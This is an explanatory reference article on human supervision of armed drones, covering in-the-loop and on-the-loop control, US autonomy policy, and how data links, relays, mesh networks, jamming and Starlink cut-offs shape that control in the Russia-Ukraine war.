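# Human Control of Autonomous Military Drones: In-the-Loop and On-the-Loop Supervision through Motherships, Relays and Command Centres

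## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew on board. A remote operator, software, or both may steer it. Armed drones either carry weapons or are themselves the weapon, and they have become the usual means of attack in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts drones' share of strike missions at roughly 80 per cent on both sides.

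Most of these drones depend on people at the other end of a data link, which carries pictures to an operator and commands to the drone by radio, satellite or cable. The link may run through a relay, a station that passes the signal round a hill or over the horizon. It may also run through a mothership, a larger aircraft, vessel or vehicle that carries and releases smaller drones. It may end in a command centre far from the fighting, where operators, analysts, lawyers and commanders work from the same information and authorise attacks. Armed forces want people to stay in charge of killing, but they also want drones that still work when the link drops or when there are more drones than people to watch them. Onboard software that finds and follows targets serves the second aim, but each task it takes over makes it less clear that anybody decides what the drone attacks.

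Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners usually describe human control of autonomous weapons in terms of a loop, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

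### The steps of an attack

Two kinds of small armed drone do much of the killing in Ukraine. An FPV (first-person view) drone is usually expendable, and its pilot steers it using live video from its camera, often straight into the target. A loitering munition flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target.

An attack by any aircraft is a sequence of steps, which the military calls the "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain", according to the American think tank CNAS (2021). Suppose a loitering munition is circling over a road behind the front, looking for a mobile air-defence launcher. A person or machine first has to find a possible target, such as a warm shape under trees, and then identify it, because it may be a launcher or a timber lorry. The next step is tracking, which keeps the camera on the same vehicle as it moves. Then comes the engagement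 decision, which is whether to attack this particular vehicle at this particular time. If the munition strikes, the last step is to assess what it hit and whether another strike is needed.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software or a person scans the road | Software scans the road | Software scans the road |
| Identify | Software proposes "launcher"; a person checks the picture | Software classifies the vehicle; a person can look | Software classifies the vehicle |
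| Track | Software keeps the camera on it | Software keeps the camera on it | Software keeps the camera on it |
| Decide | A person approves this attack | Software decides; a person can veto | Software decides |
| Strike | Software or a pilot steers the dive | Software steers the dive unless a person aborts | Software steers the dive |
| Assess | A person reviews the last pictures | A person reviews the last pictures | People learn the result later, if at all |
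| If nobody answers | The attack lapses | The attack goes ahead | There is nobody to ask; the attack goes ahead |

Software can find, identify, track and steer in all three columns. The Future of Life Institute's essay *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* makes the general point that identifying, tracking and firing can each have a different amount of human input. So a drone full of image-recognition software may have a human in the loop while a much simpler weapon has none. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that the official American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

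The "person" in the table is in practice a small crew. By CSIS's count, hitting one target with one FPV drone takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone in the package, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The person who approves the attack need not be the one flying the drone. Armed forces are also keen to automate because a method that needs so many people per strike is hard to scale.

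### When nobody answers

If the supervisor is attentive, well informed and quick, it hardly matters which of the first two arrangements a force uses. She lets the drone attack good targets, by approving the attack or not vetoing it, and refuses bad ones. The arrangements lead to different results when she gives no answer, whether because she is looking at another screen, has not decided, or never received the question.

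Suppose, for illustration, that the software proposes 100 attacks, 90 on real launchers and 10 on civilian lorries. The operator always judges correctly but answers in time for only 80 per cent of each kind, and every attack carried out destroys its target. With the human in the loop, the drones destroy 72 launchers and no lorries. With the human on the loop, they destroy all 90 launchers but also 2 lorries, because the operator did not reject those attacks in time. If the link gets worse and she answers in time for only half of each kind, the drones destroy 45 launchers and no lorries with her in the loop, and 90 launchers and 5 lorries with her on the loop.

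As answers become rarer, then, a force with humans in the loop loses its punch, and a force with humans on the loop turns by degrees into one with humans out of the loop. No setting has changed and nobody has announced a new policy. (Real operators also approve wrong targets, which the sum leaves out. Being in the loop protects against silence, not against bad judgment.)

Designers of air defence systems had to choose between these defaults decades before designers of small drones did. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, has the clearest descriptions. Israel's Iron Dome detects an incoming rocket and within a split second sends a recommended response to an operator. The interceptor launches only if the operator gives the command. The American C-RAM is a land-based gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells.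 The report quotes the writer Peter W. Singer, who says its operator has in effect only a veto, and about half a second to use it. According to a US Army publication, however, a human operator certifies the target. These accounts give the operator different roles. They may describe different settings of the gun, or one may be wrong. The German Mantis can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target. The researchers found only that its operator "has to monitor" the process. They could not establish whether the operator could override it, so they could not have told whether the operator was on the loop or out of it.

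The in-the-loop default, under which a weapon holds fire until a person approves, is not always the humane one. When a mortar shell is falling on a barracks, the people inside may die if the gun waits for an answer, and anything it shoots by mistake is usually another piece of metal in the air. On-the-loop control, under which the weapon fires unless a person objects, made its reputation in this kind of defence. When a drone is hunting vehicles along a road, a launcher that escapes today will probably be there tomorrow, and attacking the wrong lorry could kill its driver. An argument for firing without an answer in the first case needs a good deal of extra work before it applies to the second.

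### The labels and the American classes

Most writers take the three labels from *Losing Humanity*, but the report does not claim to have coined them. It says that robotic weapons "are often divided" in this way, and it quotes a US Air Force document which foresaw that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" and no longer "in the loop". The report established the three labels as a set and linked them to a campaign. Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for weapons with the human out of the loop and also for those with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to make a difference. Later users of the term tend to drop the second category.

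The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after that report came out. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The department revised the directive in January 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition of the new text, Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the 2012 directive, describes the revision as the first major update. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the revision kept the core definition.

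The US Department of Defense's current *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines three classes. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has malfunctioned. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

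Human Rights Watch matched the two sets of terms in 2013, and the Congressional Research Service still matches them the same way: "in the loop" with semi-autonomous, "on the loop" with supervised, and "out of the loop" with autonomous. This is roughly right, except that the congressional briefing separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones, whereas the directive classes supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. An American officer who says "autonomous weapon system" may therefore mean one that a human operator can switch off.

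This overlap explains some of the odder disagreements in the field. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that they have existed for decades under the usual broad definitions, which cover anti-radiation missiles, many loitering munitions and the close-in guns that most navies use against missiles. Both statements can be true, because Human Rights Watch had set the naval guns aside as merely "automatic", meaning that they run through a fixed sequence in a structured setting, while the directive's wording makes no such exception.

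The evidence on drones specifically is less clear. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later in the same paper it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Perhaps it applies a stricter standard in the first passage. Anyone who cites the paper for either claim should know about the other.

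Officials also blur the terms. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not use the phrase "in the loop". It also provides for approving weapons that select their own targets, which a rule always requiring a human in the loop would forbid.

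The definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS wants the new text to cover command software too, arguing that a program that assigns targets to a hundred drones is choosing targets even if no single drone does. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, accepts that people cannot agree on what the words mean but thinks an update would be enough. The CSIS proposal makes sense because if a distant server picks the target vehicle and the drone only flies to it, examining the drone alone will not show where the choice was made.

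### Why a homing weapon counts as semi-autonomous

The US Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, even though no human steers them after launch. A pilot might pick out a tank, fire a missile, and turn for home while the missile's seeker, a small sensor in its nose, follows the tank and steers towards it. Quite possibly no human could call the missile back.

The reason is that the class depends on who chose the target. Here the pilot chose it, and the seeker only has to reach it. The directive therefore lets a semi-autonomous weapon acquire, track and identify potential targets, draw an operator's attention to them, rank the selected targets, time the shot and perform terminal guidance (steering through the last part of the flight), as long as the operator still decides which targets to engage.

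Some missiles find their target only after launch, which makes it harder to justify calling them semi-autonomous. The seeker switches on near the expected location and locks on to what it detects there. Such a missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that nothing else is in the seeker's field of view at that moment. The classification therefore depends on a prediction about what will be there, rather than on the missile itself. If the crew chose a tank but it has moved off and a bus has stopped in its place, the missile may attack the bus.

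A semi-autonomous weapon can also lack a human in the loop in the strict sense. An engagement decision has two parts, the target and the time, and the directive allows software to decide the time. It also allows the operator to select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon choose targets within it. A whole category, such as every tank of a given model, is too broad to count as a group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* says that a loitering munition that waits for the right moment to hit a target a person designated is not an autonomous weapon, which is correct under the directive. But during a half-hour wait, a family could walk up to the targeted vehicle, and the person who approved the target did not approve a strike with them beside it.

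Gubrud (2015), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, took the objection further. He observed that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of a fully autonomous one except target selection, and that because selection can come before the search begins, an operator may in effect send the weapon out hunting. He therefore thought it mattered a great deal exactly what the human still had to do, but the 2012 text defined target selection only as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". The 2023 text instead has "identification" of a target "for engagement", which is hardly clearer, since the software is also allowed to identify potential targets. Sari (2026) is a whole paper on what selecting a target means. For a person in a control room, the practical test is probably whether she picked out this object, or only described the sort of object she wanted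 and left the software to find one.

### One drone, several classes

The classes depend on who chooses the target, so a drone can move between them in a single flight. For example, an FPV drone might have a camera, terminal guidance and a program that recognises military vehicles. Its pilot flies it by hand for the first eight minutes. If she did so until impact, the directive might not apply, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually. But she then marks a truck and lets the software fly the last few hundred metres. The drone is now semi-autonomous, because she chose the truck and the software is steering the drone to it.

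Then the truck drives under some trees and the software loses it. One version of the program hands control back to the pilot. Another looks for the nearest thing that resembles a truck and dives at it. The second version makes the drone an autonomous weapon, which a person can supervise and stop only while the picture and the abort command get through. This change may take twenty seconds and happens without any change to the aircraft.

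Some weapons already in service allow different levels of human control depending on their operating mode. *Losing Humanity* describes the SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea installed for testing along the Demilitarized Zone in 2010. It needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode in which it could fire without one. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the official definitions because many existing weapons fit several of them, depending on the mode, and gives the C-RAM as an example.

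The Pentagon deals with this by counting a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs senior approval. That is sensible for an office that has to classify a weapon before anybody uses it, but it does not much help an investigator who later wants to know whether a person chose the target. She needs to know which mode the drone was in at the time and which steps the software was performing. "In the loop" and "on the loop" describe human control of a particular function at a particular moment, so a brochure that applies either phrase to a whole aircraft leaves out most of what she needs.

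### Meaningful human control and the five conditions

None of these labels describes how much real influence the person had over the attack. For that, diplomats and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It means that people should have enough information, time, authority and means to govern the use of force, and should be accountable for it. Nobody has settled how much is enough. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level for every case. Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet that standard, and the answer isn't clear from the wording. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists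 (2026) considers "meaningful" just as bad, calling it overly vague and far too contentious, and suggests "mindful" instead, to emphasise deliberate, conscious judgment. That term describes the operator's state of mind but not whether her abort button works. Philosophers' theories of what makes control meaningful mostly concern what people decide before launch.

A vague standard is hard to apply to a radio relay or a screen in a command centre, so this reference uses its own working list of five more concrete conditions, given below. They are not law, and no government has adopted them as a set.

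- Information. The person knows enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's behaviour to judge the attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, in a 2016 briefing paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, asked for accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
- Time. There is long enough to take that information in and act on it. Roff and Moyes called for timely human judgment and action.
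- Authority. The person has the power under her orders to say yes or no. This one owes most to Article 36, which wanted human control over each individual attack and not merely over the weapon in general; somebody must then be entitled to refuse an attack.
- A working means to stop. A command to abort exists, reaches the weapon and has an effect. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, recommended in 2021 that states require effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. The US Department of Defense have a milder counterpart in their principle that AI should be "governable", so that people can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.
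- A person who answers for the attack. One can name her afterwards, and she had a real part in the decision. Roff and Moyes included accountability among their elements, and the American directive keeps military personnel responsible for the AI they use.

Whether an operator is in or on the loop does not determine whether the conditions are met. An operator in the loop who has three seconds and a smeared thermal image to approve a strike has authority and a means to stop it, but she lacks information and time, so her approval provides little control. An operator on the loop may satisfy all five conditions if he is supervising one slow drone with a clear picture and a minute to think. The pilot who fired the homing missile had plenty of information when he chose the tank, but he cannot stop the missile now. Armies have accepted this for decades, largely because such a missile flies for only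 seconds or minutes, which leaves little time for the target to change. A drone can circle for an hour, so it is much less safe to assume that what the pilot saw at launch is still true when the drone dives.

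## How data links and relays carry a strike decision

An operator relies on the data link to see whether the road has changed since launch. The link brings her a picture and carries her decision back. Transmission takes time in both directions, and either direction can fail while the other still works.

### Once round the circuit

Suppose an FPV drone is closing on a truck. Its camera takes perhaps thirty frames a second, so it may take up to a thirtieth of a second to capture a change in the scene. A processor on the drone compresses the frames because raw video would overload most radios. The drone transmits the compressed video, a receiver decompresses it, and a screen or a pair of goggles displays it. The operator looks and decides. Her command travels back as a short burst of data, and the drone's flight computer carries it out.

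Engineers call the delay in either direction latency, and the delay from camera lens to screen "glass-to-glass" latency. *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023), a survey, defines glass-to-glass latency as the sum of the delays from capture, encoding, transmission, decoding and display. The radio link accounts only for the transmission delay, which is often not the largest. *AirSwarm* (2025) reports about 175 milliseconds of video delay even with a small quadcopter hovering ten metres from its controller, and attributes it mostly to compression and the limits of the Wi-Fi connection. Commands to the same drone took about 26 milliseconds.

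Pilots can avoid the compression delay by using analogue video. *Massive MIMO for Drone Communications* (2017) puts standard compression at about 50 milliseconds and the total delay from capture to display at more than 120, and gives this as the reason drone racers used analogue systems. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) reports a video delay of 48 milliseconds with an FPV camera and goggles.

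Anyone who quotes a latency figure for a drone should therefore say what it covers. Network engineers usually report how long a packet takes to go there and back, which leaves out the delay added by the camera, the compression and the screen. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) measured the full delay for remote-controlled cars, using a lamp, a light sensor, a camera and a monitor to time the picture from the camera lens to the monitor screen.

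Compression also works less well in a dive. It saves data by sending mainly what has changed since the last frame, which suits a drone cruising over fields. In a dive almost everything in view changes at once, so the drone must send either more data or a worse picture when the operator most needs to see who is standing beside the truck.

An operator's commands need far less bandwidth than the video she watches. *ReDrone5G* (2026), a trial of drone control over mobile networks, allowed up to 25 megabits a second for high-definition video. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* sent 21-byte commands thirty times a second, which is about 5 kilobits a second, or one five-thousandth as much. A link too weak for usable video may still carry an abort command, so an operator may still be able to stop an attack after losing the video that would show her she should.

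### What each kind of link adds

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so a signal crosses a direct link of 20 kilometres in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Light moves about a third more slowly through glass, taking roughly five microseconds per kilometre, so it takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel each way through 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. On both kinds of link, the camera, the compression and the screen cause nearly all the delay.

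A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of 35,786 kilometres, and a signal takes about 240 milliseconds to go up and come down again. Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, uses satellites at around 550 kilometres, where the same trip takes about 4 milliseconds. Real connections are slower because the signal also passes through ground stations and the ordinary internet. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025) reports that a round trip measured aboard airliners took 44 milliseconds over Starlink, compared with 703 to 757 milliseconds over rival services that rely wholly or partly on higher orbits.

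Starlink's delay also depends on where the signal comes back to earth. In Japan, *StarRTT* (2026) recorded an average round trip of about 35 milliseconds where one satellite could see both the user and a ground station, and more than 40 where the signal apparently had to pass between satellites. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) found that a round trip from Oulu in Finland to Frankfurt took 55 milliseconds, but one to a server in Oulu took 90, because the data went to Frankfurt first and returned overland. A command centre near the drone can therefore have a longer delay than one in Germany. *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) also found that the delay spikes on a fifteen-second cycle, when the connection is handed over, so an average makes the link look slightly better than it is.

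*Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives a delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way for American military drones flown from another continent. The figures come from a 2005 Dutch report, so the upper one may be out of date. The lower one can hardly shrink on a geostationary link, because the signal's travel time accounts for almost all of it.

The table adds the time the picture takes to arrive to the time the command takes. It allows 120 milliseconds for a digital picture on any link, except in the last row, where the estimate already covers the whole path. The totals are rough and probably too low, because they assume that no data is lost on the way.

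| Link | Delay round the circuit, without the person | Distance a lorry at 50 km/h covers meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| FPV camera and goggles, direct radio | about 0.08 s | 1 m |
| Digital video, 20 km of fibre | about 0.12 s | 2 m |
| Digital video, Starlink | about 0.16 s | 2 m |
| Digital video, services using higher orbits | about 0.85 s | 12 m |
| US military satellite path (2005 estimate) | 0.5 to 2 s | 7 to 28 m |

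A two-second delay hardly affects a decision about whether a parked vehicle is a launcher, but it matters a great deal for steering. Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel, put 29 fighter pilots through 348 simulated dogfights with different delays between their controls and the aircraft. He scored each fight by the pilot's position, from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to +1 (directly behind). In fights that began at high speed, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4 points. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and with delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also struggled to control their speed.

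A dogfight is much more demanding than a dive on a truck, and he warns against treating his results as a forecast of combat. But they do suggest a good reason for terminal guidance. If software on board does the fast steering, the link only has to carry a person's slower yes-or-no decision. The problem is that the same software also lets the attack continue when the link is down.

### The horizon

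Most drone radios need a clear line between the two antennas, and sooner or later the curve of the earth gets in the way. The usual estimate of the limit is

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the distance in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antennas in metres. It comes from Pythagoras. Seen from height h, the horizon lies about √(2Rh) away, where R is the radius of the earth. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which engineers allow for by pretending that the radius is a third larger than it is. With that radius each antenna reaches 4.12√h kilometres to its own horizon, and the two distances add up.

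An antenna on a 10-metre mast has a radio horizon of 13 kilometres. A drone at 100 metres has one of 41 kilometres, so the two can communicate up to about 54 kilometres apart. If the drone descends to 2 metres, its horizon shrinks to 6 kilometres and the maximum distance between them to 19. A relay aircraft at 1,000 metres has a horizon of 130 kilometres, so it can reach the same low drone from about 136 kilometres.

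The formula also fits much larger aircraft. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a campaign group's account of the American drone programme, gives a limit of about 170 miles (274 kilometres) for the direct radio that local crews use to launch and land Reapers. The formula gives almost exactly the same distance for a 10-metre mast and an aircraft at 4,000 metres.

All these distances are upper limits that assume a smooth earth. Hills, houses and trees block the line of sight at much shorter distances. *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that trees once protected Ukrainian forest roads from FPV drones by interfering with radio signals. It cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has since become a government adviser and is the source of much of the public knowledge about drone links in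 this war.

An attack brings the drone down into this clutter. A drone attacking a truck 30 kilometres from the 10-metre mast would drop out of radio sight at a height of 17 metres over flat, empty ground, and a good deal higher if a wood or a row of houses stood in between. TWZ's *FPV Drone Motherships That Also Relay Their Signals Offer Huge Advantages* describes the resulting loss of connection in the final attack run as one of the basic limitations of FPV drones. At 110 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 300 metres in about ten seconds, which is enough time for a child to walk out from behind a truck.

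### Jamming

A radio receiver has to pick out a faint signal from everything else that reaches its antenna, and a jammer adds noise until the receiver can't. Whether it succeeds depends on the relative strength of the signal and the noise at the receiver. Because radio signals weaken quickly with distance, a modest jammer nearby can drown out a powerful transmitter far away. This is the other reason links fail late. As a drone dives at a defended vehicle, it gets closer to the vehicle's jammer while the operator stays in place.

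The two directions of the link can also fail separately. The drone receives the commands, while the operator or a relay receives the video. A jammer beside the target may therefore block the commands without interrupting the video, so the operator can still see the attack but can no longer stop it.

Michael Carey argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that jamming has already made the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead" in the belt on either side of the Ukrainian front. Operators there routinely lose the link, he writes, and their part in the attack often ends when the software locks on to the target, hundreds of metres from impact.

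He makes one large exception, for drones guided by fibre-optic cable. A drone that unspools a thin glass fibre behind it has no radio link to jam and gives off no radio signal for the enemy to find. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian fibre drones reached about 7 kilometres into Ukrainian positions in early spring 2025 and about 20 that summer. The cable can catch on vegetation and break, and its weight means a smaller warhead or a shorter range. But the video usually lasts until impact, so the pilot can turn the drone away at the last moment if she sees a reason to.

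### Relays, repeaters and meshes

The cheapest way to get a radio signal past an obstacle is to put an antenna above it. Russian units do this by mounting a repeater on one drone to pass on signals for others. According to the Institute for the Study of War, FPV drones normally have a range of 5 to 15 kilometres, while the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, can now reach up to 50 with the support of repeaters. Russian forces also reportedly kept one Orlan reconnaissance drone 70 to 80 kilometres from the front as a repeater for another Orlan, which was inspecting an airfield near Myrhorod, 140 kilometres from the border.

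TWZ notes that an enemy can detect and locate the signals a relay has to transmit, and that shooting the relay down makes the FPV drones that depend on it useless. Some relays also carry the drones they serve, which makes them even bigger targets. One relay may serve several attack drones, so a single hit can cut all of them off from their supervisors.

Russian developers have tried to combine relays with fibre-optic cable. In autumn 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported a pro-Kremlin military blogger's claim that a fibre-optic repeater drone could connect several attack drones and extend their range to 50 or 60 kilometres. No independent source appears to have confirmed this. In the same period a Russian company told the state news agency TASS that its Fors FPV drone had hit a target at a record 38 kilometres using a repeater. The company sells the drone, so this figure also deserves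 caution. Beskrestnov's observation that Russian crews had increasingly used repeaters over the previous six months is easier to believe because he is on the Ukrainian side.

Repeaters can also be placed on the ground, on a roof or in a tree. They are cheap and hard to spot, but a low antenna has a shorter line of sight, so covering the same distance takes more repeaters.

A mesh network connects such stations. Each radio passes on its neighbours' traffic, with each transfer between radios called a hop, and if one path fails the data takes another. The Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026) quotes the RAND researcher Michael Bohnert, who compares a chain of relays to a line of people passing buckets to a fire, and a mesh to three or four lines side by side that can also pass buckets across. He thinks a mesh lets Russian forces control drones at two to four times the range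 of a direct link. Many mesh radios switch rapidly between frequencies, which makes them harder to jam. Keeping neighbouring radios close together also helps, because the wanted signal arrives stronger, but it gives up some range.

The head of a networking equipment company told the newspaper that the Chinese radio on Russian drones can support up to 63 hops, but every relay adds delay and reduces the network's data rate. According to the Turkish site DonanımHaber (*Rusya, mesh ağlarla Ukrayna'nın derinliklerine uzanan bir dron ağı kurdu*), Beskrestnov says that chains usually have only two or three intermediate links because more would make control too sluggish.

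The one published figure for the delay is hard to reconcile with that. VietNamNet's *Trạm MESH Nga ẩn mình giữa lòng Kyiv* puts it at 7 to 10 milliseconds a hop but does not make its source clear. At that rate, three hops would add at most 30 milliseconds, less than video compression does. The figure may be a manufacturer's, for ideal conditions. Or the limit may be the data rate, because radios that repeat one another's traffic on a shared channel have to take turns. The delay the pilot notices would then come from a video stream that exceeds the link's remaining capacity.

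Some drones use the mobile phone network. When Ukraine attacked five Russian airfields on 1 June 2025 with more than 100 drones, the aircraft received instructions and sent back pictures over mobile networks, according to Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* (2026). Russian drones used modems only to report their position in late 2023, then to send video in early 2024 and to receive commands later that year. Mobile modems are cheap and light, but they work only where there is coverage, and an operator using the enemy's network loses the link if the enemy shuts it down.

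### How reliable is a chain?

Suppose, for illustration, that each hop works 95 per cent of the time when needed. A message that has to cross three hops then gets through about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). About one message in seven is lost, even though each link is reliable on its own.

With a second chain that is equally reliable and fails independently of the first, the operator gets through about 98 per cent of the time, because both chains are down together only 0.143 × 0.143, or about 2 per cent, of the time. Bohnert's crossing bucket lines raise the figure above 99 per cent. They let traffic change chains at every relay, so the link is interrupted only when both relays at the same stage fail.

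These gains require the chains to fail independently. If one jammer covers both chains, it interrupts them together, and the pair is no more reliable than a single chain, at 86 per cent. Even ten chains would be no better under the same jammer. A fault in a type of modem that every relay carries has the same effect, as does a decision by the company that runs the network.

A link that works 98 per cent of the time over a whole flight may work much less often in the half-minute that contains the engagement decision. Interruptions cluster around the moment of attack, when the drone is low and the jamming is heavy.

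### Russia loses Starlink and builds a mesh

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both came to depend on Starlink. American sanctions forbid its sale to Russia, but Russian units obtained terminals through third countries and mounted some on attack drones. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* that this let the drones get past Ukrainian jamming of radio and satellite navigation.

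The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes how the service ended. The signal was first blocked for any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, which affected drones but not people in trenches. On 2 February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced a list of registered terminals, and all others were to lose their connection. Ukrainian officials said that by 5 February Russian terminals along the front had stopped working. Some Ukrainian terminals had stopped working too, and one officer reported that two of her combat positions had lost communications.

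Beskrestnov called the Starlink shutdown a catastrophe for Russia, but officers at the front were less sure. In the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, one said assaults had slowed, others had noticed no difference, and a drone operator expected the shutdown to gain Ukraine only a few weeks.

Russia had no comparable satellites. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Russian drone flew in 2025 using a signal from the geostationary satellite Yamal-601, but Beskrestnov pointed out that this satellite covers only part of Ukraine, the delay is long, and the antennas are too big and heavy for drones. Mesh radios were the practical substitute. TechRadar's *Chinese-made mesh modems are giving Russian drones longer-range control over Ukraine* dates the first traces of them to 2024 and their wide adoption to the months after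 the Starlink cut-off. Russian units first fitted them to the long-range Shahed (which Russia calls Geran) and its cheap companion, the Gerbera, which began as a decoy. They later fitted them to the short-range Molniya, as UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones* reports.

An ordinary Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch. A camera and a return link let a pilot aim it in flight. On 1 October 2025 Russian sources published footage of such a drone striking a moving locomotive in the Chernihiv region. Beskrestnov thought at the time that such use was still limited, and that Russia would save these drones for railways and heavy equipment.

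A year later a source in Ukraine's defence ministry told the Kyiv Independent that long-range drones over the capital were now "operating essentially like FPV drones". On 29 September 2026 Russia released footage of a jet-powered Geran-5 hitting the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. According to Beskrestnov's reconstruction, a second jet-powered drone circled nearly three kilometres up, filming and relaying the signal. From that height the horizon formula gives a range of almost 240 kilometres to a 10-metre mast, well beyond the 150 to 175 kilometres given in one published analysis as the possible range of live control. The newspaper describes that live-control range as about twice the one Beskrestnov gave in 2025, though the Institute for the Study of War quoted him that October as saying up to 200 kilometres. The two 2025 figures may be measured from different points.

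He also believes that one to three mesh relays are hidden in Kyiv, and that one of them guided the drone that struck the headquarters of Ukraine's security service. He infers this because no other Shahed was in the air to act as a relay. Nobody has produced a hidden relay as evidence, but the head of the networking company agreed that a radio in a flat with an internet connection could serve as one.

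### Ukraine loses its own connection

Ukraine's fast drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink. During the night of 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began to lose service above about 160 kilometres an hour, without warning to Ukrainian forces, and units cancelled missions. In Mint's *Ukraine says SpaceX's Starlink curbs without warning hamper drone strikes on Russia*, the 7th Rapid Reaction Corps describes connections that dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. In that time the drones would have flown between 300 and 670 metres with nobody able to see their video.

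It is still unclear who gave the order. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) states that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House. Blann and Morton (2026), in *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption*, report that President Trump said he had not made the decision, that the secretaries of state and defence denied any involvement by the administration, and that the vice president hinted at coordination with Musk. Business Standard's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed curbs after Ukraine service restored* reports Musk's statements that Ukraine had broken the rules of the civilian service by using it for "offensive drone strikes to kill people", that SpaceX had closed this loophole, and that the US government controls Starshield. Beskrestnov replied that Ukraine physically could not use the civilian service for medium-range and long-range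 attack drones. Mint's *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal after week-long disruption* reports that the civilian service works only up to 70 to 90 kilometres an hour.

On 24 October the Ukrainian defence ministry announced that Starshield was working again at speeds above 400 kilometres an hour. On 12 November President Zelensky said that the limit had returned, and that Russian drones had got through because Ukrainian interceptors could not fly fast enough to catch them. The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026) quotes SpaceX's reply from the technology site Ars Technica: "This is false. There has been no change." Two soldiers interviewed in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) said that the cap was still in force in mid-November. UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations* reports that a Ukrainian diplomat in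 Washington has called the matter unresolved.

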